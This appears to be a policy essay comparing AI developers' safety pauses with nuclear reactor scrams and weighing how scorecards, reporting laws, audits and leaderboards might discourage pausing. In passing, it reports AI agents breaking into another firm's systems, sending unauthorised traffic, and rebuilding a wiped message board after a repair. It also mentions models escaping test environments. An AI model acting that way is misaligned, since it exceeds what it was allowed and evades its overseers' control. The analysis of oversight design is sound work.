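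The objection applies to nearly every pause in the table. A tripped reactor stops sending power to the grid, and the operator has to report the scram, so outsiders can tell that it happened and roughly how long it lasted. A halted training run leaves no such trace. Outside evaluators have seen parts of the developers' systems. The non-profit groups METR and Redwood Research, for example, found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring, though they had not verified the repairs when OpenAI announced its restart in October. But the public has had to rely mainly on the companies' own statements, often made weeks after the event, for when the pauses began, how long they lasted and how much they covered.

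## Measures that could penalise an AI developer for pausing

Nobody appears to score AI developers on how often they pause, and nobody seems to have compared such a score with a scram count. The claim that a measure could discourage pauses therefore rests on analogy, without pilot tests or yearly data to support it. Still, scorecards, reporting laws, audits and capability rankings all affect how much a company loses by pausing, and most of them are new enough to change.

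### A published number of stops

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to proposing a pause count. It calls for every developer to state publicly who inside the company can stop a training run or a release, who outside it checks the decision, and what happens when AI systems build their successors faster than anyone can check them. Each answer should include a responsible person's name, a date, a number, and a stop that somebody has used or tested. The numbers it suggests include how many decisions the company recorded, how many it changed after a challenge, and how many it stopped.

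They also write that "a count of stops is not a score", because frequent stops may come from vigilant supervisors or from poor control earlier on. They consider the reasons for stops more informative than the total, and think the best number is how many decisions changed after a challenge, before any stop was needed.

Readers could easily ignore that warning. The NRC told its staff in 1988 not to rank plants by their indicators, and a year later INPO complained that regional staff were using the indicators to pressure plant personnel. Once companies publish how many decisions they stopped, any newspaper can rank them by that number.

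The proposal also gives companies a mild incentive to stop, because a company that has never used or tested its power to stop must say so. A company could avoid this admission by staging a drill in front of observers, but that would be fairly harmless gaming, like the extra emergency drills that the NRC decided to allow at nuclear plants.

### Scorecards grade the promise

The best-known scorecard is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the July 2026 edition, a panel of seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators. None of the indicators covers pauses, but the panel did look at written commitments, and criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping their pledges to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from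 safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had put anything durable in its place.

An earlier scorecard, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), also graded the text of company policies. One criterion was a policy of pausing development until a company's controls were good enough. Four of the 12 companies got 50%, the highest mark given, and the other eight got 25% or less. Anthropic, which at the time was committed to pausing the training of more capable models, got the same 50% as xAI, which had written only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system".

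Both scorecards give a company credit for pledging to pause, even if it never does, and no credit on that criterion for pausing without a pledge. Anthropic discarded some training in February 2026 and froze changes to its training environments in April. It made both decisions before the index's evidence cutoff on 3 June but did not describe them until the end of August, so the panel could not have considered them.

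The index probably has little influence on decisions to pause. The overall score is the average of the scores in the six areas, so losing a full letter grade in one area lowers it by only 0.17 points on a scale that runs to 4.3. That is less than Anthropic's lead over OpenAI (0.38) or OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind (0.27). A bad grade also does not trigger an inspection, unlike a white scram indicator at a reactor.

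A new indicator, which covers major safety incidents and how companies respond to them, could affect pauses more directly. If a company pauses after one of its models breaks into another firm's systems, the panel may view its response more favourably, but it may also learn of the break-in from the announcement of the pause. Under another indicator, companies get credit for reporting serious incidents to governments. The panel applies no fixed weights within an area, so a company cannot know in advance which effect will be larger. The Future of Life Institute also acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

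### Reporting laws and the incentive to look

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most capable models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office. They have 15 days after discovering an incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most categories involve actual harm, such as a loss of control over a model that kills or injures someone, but one covers a model that deceives its developer to get round its controls in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to send a first report within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

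None of these regimes treats a pause as an incident, so they work like an indicator that counts only automatic scrams. If q is the chance that continuing would lead to a reportable incident, pausing reduces the developer's expected number of reports by q. An early pause is also arguably more useful than a reactor trip made a few seconds before the automatic limit, because it may prevent the harm altogether.

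These reports go to officials, whereas anyone can look up a reactor's white rating. A report that isn't made public should hurt a company's reputation less than a white rating hurts a utility's. That would weaken any incentive the laws create, good or bad, and leave the public with little information.

These laws are more likely to discourage investigation than pausing. A company that stops work to investigate will usually find more to report than one that carries on, and California's reporting deadline runs from the discovery of an incident. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that Anthropic reviewed roughly 141,000 records of its own tests after the Hugging Face break-in and found three incidents, later four. Much the same happened with the maintenance backlog that INPO described in 1989.

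SB 53 also affects how developers word pause commitments. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, or face civil penalties. A developer that promises to stop at a threshold and then doesn't may be breaking the law, but it avoids that risk if it never makes the promise. This gives whoever drafts the framework a reason to hedge, just as whoever writes a reactor's procedures has a reason to limit the conditions that require a trip.

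Anthropic withdrew its own commitment less than two months after the law took effect, but there is no evidence that the law played a part. The Future of Life Institute links the industry-wide retreat to competition, since some companies made their pledges conditional on what rivals do.

Governments have mostly left the decision to stop with the developer. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed 40 AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. US state AI laws impose duties to report, assess or disclose, but give nobody the power to halt a system in operation.

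### Audits under the White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord on AI safety. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train frontier models should have internal controls, a team that checks those controls, an external auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." None of its four commitments, quoted in full in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), mentions pauses.

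The external auditor has to judge whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. If a monitor catches a model probing the network during training and the company halts the run for two weeks, one auditor could take the halt as proof that detection worked and another as proof that containment failed. As Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, the signatories have no common auditor and no single testing method, so two companies could pause for the same reason and get opposite reports.

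The accord also commits companies to fixing any issue that the checks reveal. An open-ended pause, such as OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, could look like an unfixed issue in an audit report. That might put some pressure on managers to restart work to close the item. An auditor could easily avoid this by treating a paused activity as a safe state, with nothing to fix until the company wants to resume.

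The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and they could use those meetings to decide how audits should treat pauses. INPO and its member utilities made a similar choice when they left manual trips out of their indicator. However, the signatories would be deciding how auditors judge them, and the auditors may not be very independent. The index's panel found that almost no developer gets a truly independent review of its safety evaluations, partly because developers pay some of the outside testers.

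### Capability rankings

Rankings of model capability penalise some pauses, though nobody intended this. A public leaderboard compares released models, so a company that holds one back for any reason loses ground as its rivals release theirs. The Future of Life Institute used one such leaderboard, Arena, to help decide which companies to grade in its index. It kept the Chinese developer DeepSeek in the index for one more edition, although DeepSeek had no model in the top ten at the time of selection.

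A long shutdown for repairs adds no scrams to a nuclear plant's record, though it makes each scram already there weigh more in the scram rate, as happened at Callaway. Leaderboards lack this protection and are more like a ranking of plants by electricity sold, which falls during a shutdown.

How much a pause hurts a developer's leaderboard ranking depends on its length and on which activity stops. Halting external cybersecurity tests has no effect, shelving a release hurts the ranking immediately, and delaying pretraining may not affect it for many months. A company that cared mainly about its ranking would keep its pauses short and pause only activities that don't affect the ranking.

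But a leaderboard mostly reflects competition that would exist anyway. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a company that paused alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world safer. *The Closing Window* (2026) applies similar reasoning to states, which risk falling behind rivals if they slow down alone.

*Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that if the current industry leaders suspended operations, this could provide years to build an international pause. That argument is about several leaders stopping together, so it does not help a single company that fears losing its lead.

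### A decision with no automatic trip behind it

If an indicator counts all scrams, a precautionary reactor trip adds an average of 1 − p scrams to the count, where p is the chance that the reactor would have tripped anyway. For an AI developer that pauses, p is the chance that it would have been forced to stop if it had carried on. No protection system covers a whole training programme, so something else would have to force the stop.

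Governments have occasionally stopped the use of an AI model. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using it and a less restricted version called Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign nationals, so it withdrew both models from everyone and finished restoring access on 1 July, by Perez's account. The order was an export-control measure, and the government had no standing rule for stopping an AI model. A month later Hugging Face's own defences stopped the intrusion by OpenAI's agents before anyone there knew where it came from.

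Perez also had two language models from different laboratories code some 1,400 cases of harm from a public database of AI incidents. Nobody stopped the system in about 80% of the 1,213 cases retained, which suggests a p of roughly 0.2 even when the danger is real. This estimate is crude, because the cases include deepfakes, fraud and vehicles as well as autonomous agents, and because stopping a product in use differs from halting a training run. More autonomous systems were also more likely to be stopped, so p may be higher for the models that worry people most.

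The table below compares this figure with the reactor examples. The value for a developer with a doubtful sign of trouble is a guess.

| Who decides, and on what evidence | p | Weight against stopping under a total count |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor crew, doubtful reading | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Reactor crew, clear upset | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| AI developer, doubtful sign | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| AI developer, real danger | 0.2 | 0.8 |

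When the danger is uncertain, a developer that pauses is only slightly worse off than a reactor crew that trips the reactor manually. The gap widens as the danger becomes clear, because the crew's penalty almost disappears once the reactor would trip anyway, while the developer's barely shrinks. A company with good evidence of danger therefore faces about the same penalty for pausing as a crew would for tripping the reactor over one odd reading.

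As with a reactor, 1 − p multiplies both the commercial cost of stopping and the penalty for a counted pause, so a low p does not raise the penalty's share of the total. That share is probably small for a developer, because a pause can use up much of its lead over rivals, while a worse grade from a non-profit brings no sanction. The share would grow if a regulator or a large customer attached consequences to the count.

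Rosenbacke and colleagues want independent evaluators inside each developer to have authority to stop certain actions, such as starting a very large training run or releasing a highly capable model. A fund that all the developers contribute to would pay the evaluators. If their presence raised p, the probability that the developer would be stopped anyway, from 0.2 to 0.7, the weight against a voluntary pause would fall from 0.8 to 0.3, because a company that expects to be stopped soon loses less by pausing first. This weight applies to lost revenue as well as to any indicator that counts pauses.

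The worry is also more serious for AI than for reactors. In 2000, senior managers feared that the scram count would discourage manual trips, but the operators who would make the decision mostly dismissed the concern. At an AI company, the executives who decide on a long pause also answer to investors and the press, so the score can influence their decision directly. Holmström and Milgrom suggested giving measured and unmeasured tasks to different people, which here would mean giving the power to stop to someone whose pay does not depend on releases. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest something similar, citing the cord that any worker on a Toyota assembly line can pull to stop the factory without punishment.

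### Few developers and no denominator

The scram indicator depends on having many similar plants, and this is where the analogy with AI developers is weakest. The NRC set its threshold at a level that about 95% of roughly 100 reactors met. With six AI companies, the worst performer makes up 17% of the group, so nobody could identify an outlier this way.

Small numbers would also make it very hard to tell whether a count was discouraging pauses. By the rough calculation that gave 350 reactor-years for manual scrams, detecting a one-third fall requires a period long enough for about 118 events to occur at the old rate. Three companies made at least 11 pauses public in 2026. At that pace, a researcher would need more than ten years of data with the count and more than ten without it, in an industry whose methods change every few months.

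AI development also has no obvious equivalent of a reactor's critical hours. If one developer makes 100 training runs a year and another makes 10, and each halts two, the second pauses ten times as often per run, but its runs may be ten times as large. Dividing by computing power would correct for size, but it would also make a company's rate look better whenever it trained more, which seems a poor incentive for a safety measure to create.

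A scram has a clear physical definition, but the NRC and the nuclear industry spent decades arguing about which ones were "unplanned". AI developers' pauses in 2026 ranged from discarding three days of training to delaying a whole model for six weeks. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have said they would support an industry-wide pause under some conditions, but the Future of Life Institute found that the proposals do not define what would trigger the pause, what would end it or who would decide.

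Outsiders would also have to take most pauses on trust. According to the Effective Altruism Forum post, it might be hard to become 95% confident from the company's word alone that Google DeepMind had suspended its most advanced work, but fairly easy to reach 75% if the statement was concrete and detailed. A partial pause, in which some training continues, is even harder to check. Under any measure that gives credit for pausing, a company could therefore claim a pause that required no sacrifice or never happened.

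These problems are good reasons not to build a pause count, but one could still do harm. Even a badly defined number can embarrass a company, which can respond by relabelling its pauses instead of making fewer.

### The case for keeping pauses on the record

A pause can be evidence of a real problem, even when pausing was the right decision. If a developer has to halt training three times in a summer because its models got out of their test environments, the public should know. In 1989 the NRC made the same argument for collecting data on manual scrams, because a manual trip at Salem had masked a failure of the automatic system.

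A bare count of pauses would leave out much of the history of the OpenAI incident. Rosenbacke and colleagues, citing a report by a UN scientific panel, recount that engineers noticed some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. At one point OpenAI rebuilt the service that the agents had been using and wiped their message board, but within days of the tests restarting, the agents had built a new board. A tally would record this as one interruption, whereas a short account of what stopped, why, and what had changed before work resumed would show that the first repair had failed.

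Companies that publish accounts of their pauses already risk hostile letters and headlines. If scorecards and regulators ignored pauses completely, companies would have even less reason to publish these accounts.

Regulators need indicators for a fleet of 100 reactors because few people can follow every event at every plant. With only eleven pauses a year, anyone interested can read about each one, so a score would save little effort.

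### Ways to treat a pause

The table compares a count of all pauses with four alternatives.

| Design | Effect on a decision to pause | Easiest way to game it |
|---|---|---|
| Count every pause | Discourages it, by 1 − p | Call the pause a delay |
| Leave pauses out | None | Present a forced halt as a voluntary one |
| Record pauses by cause, without a score | Slight, through publicity | Choose a flattering cause |
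| Score the underlying incident | Depends on whether the incident would come out anyway | Stop looking for incidents |
| Score failures to pause | Encourages it | Write triggers that never apply |

A company could avoid a count of pauses mainly by how it words its schedule. If it never publishes a start date for its next training run, it can never be late, and if it publishes a date two months later than it needs, it can pause for six weeks and still be on time. If only pauses above a minimum length counted, companies would have a reason to keep pauses just under that length, as the NRC's time limits gave plants a reason to wait.

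Some of this gaming would be useful, because companies would have a reason to schedule holds if scheduled holds did not count as pauses. Anthropic's 14-day wait after training a new model is already a hold of this kind. An expected hold is easier to explain than a sudden stop, and nobody has to win an argument under pressure to start it.

Excluding pauses from a measure avoids penalising them, but a company could use the exemption to obscure bad news. After a break-in, it could call the resulting halt a voluntary safety pause and say little about the break-in itself. The exemption therefore works only if incidents are reported separately.

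Recording pauses by cause gives outsiders the most information, but it also brings some publicity. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a workable form for these records, in which the outside supervisor would read the full record of a decision and the public would get a summary. The names of the people who objected would stay with the supervisor, so that junior staff could object safely. The stated cause may be unreliable, because a company can usually find a precautionary reason for a halt that an incident made unavoidable. An auditor under the White House accord could compare the stated reason with the company's internal logs, if the company gave access to them.

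Whether scoring developers on the underlying incident discourages pausing depends on how likely the incident is to become public if they pause and if they carry on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has just discovered an incident. If it pauses, the incident has a 0.9 chance of becoming public. If it carries on quietly, that chance is 0.4, but there is also a 0.2 chance of a further incident that becomes public. Pausing then adds 0.9 − 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.3 incidents to its expected score. If an enforced reporting law raises the 0.4 to 0.9, pausing instead reduces the expected score by 0.2. A score based on incidents is therefore fair to companies that pause only if companies that carry on also have to report. It also needs some check that companies are looking for incidents, since otherwise a company could improve its score by searching less.

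Scoring developers on their failures to pause, instead of counting their pauses, would encourage them to pause when they should. Like the go-around rate in aviation, the score would be based on the occasions that called for action, which would also supply a denominator. It needs written triggers, and a few exist, such as OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alarms. But a company with no triggers would record no failures, and companies have been weakening their pledges. A regulator or scorecard would therefore have to grade the triggers as well as compliance with them, and existing scorecards already grade the triggers.

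A developer could also satisfy a trigger by stopping for a day and then continuing as before. Rosenbacke and colleagues want each developer to publish in advance what it must complete before the next major step, including specified tests and a review of any serious incident. They expect companies to game these criteria "from the day they matter", so they want the outside supervisor to keep the raw logs, audit a sample of decisions and publish any change to the rules.
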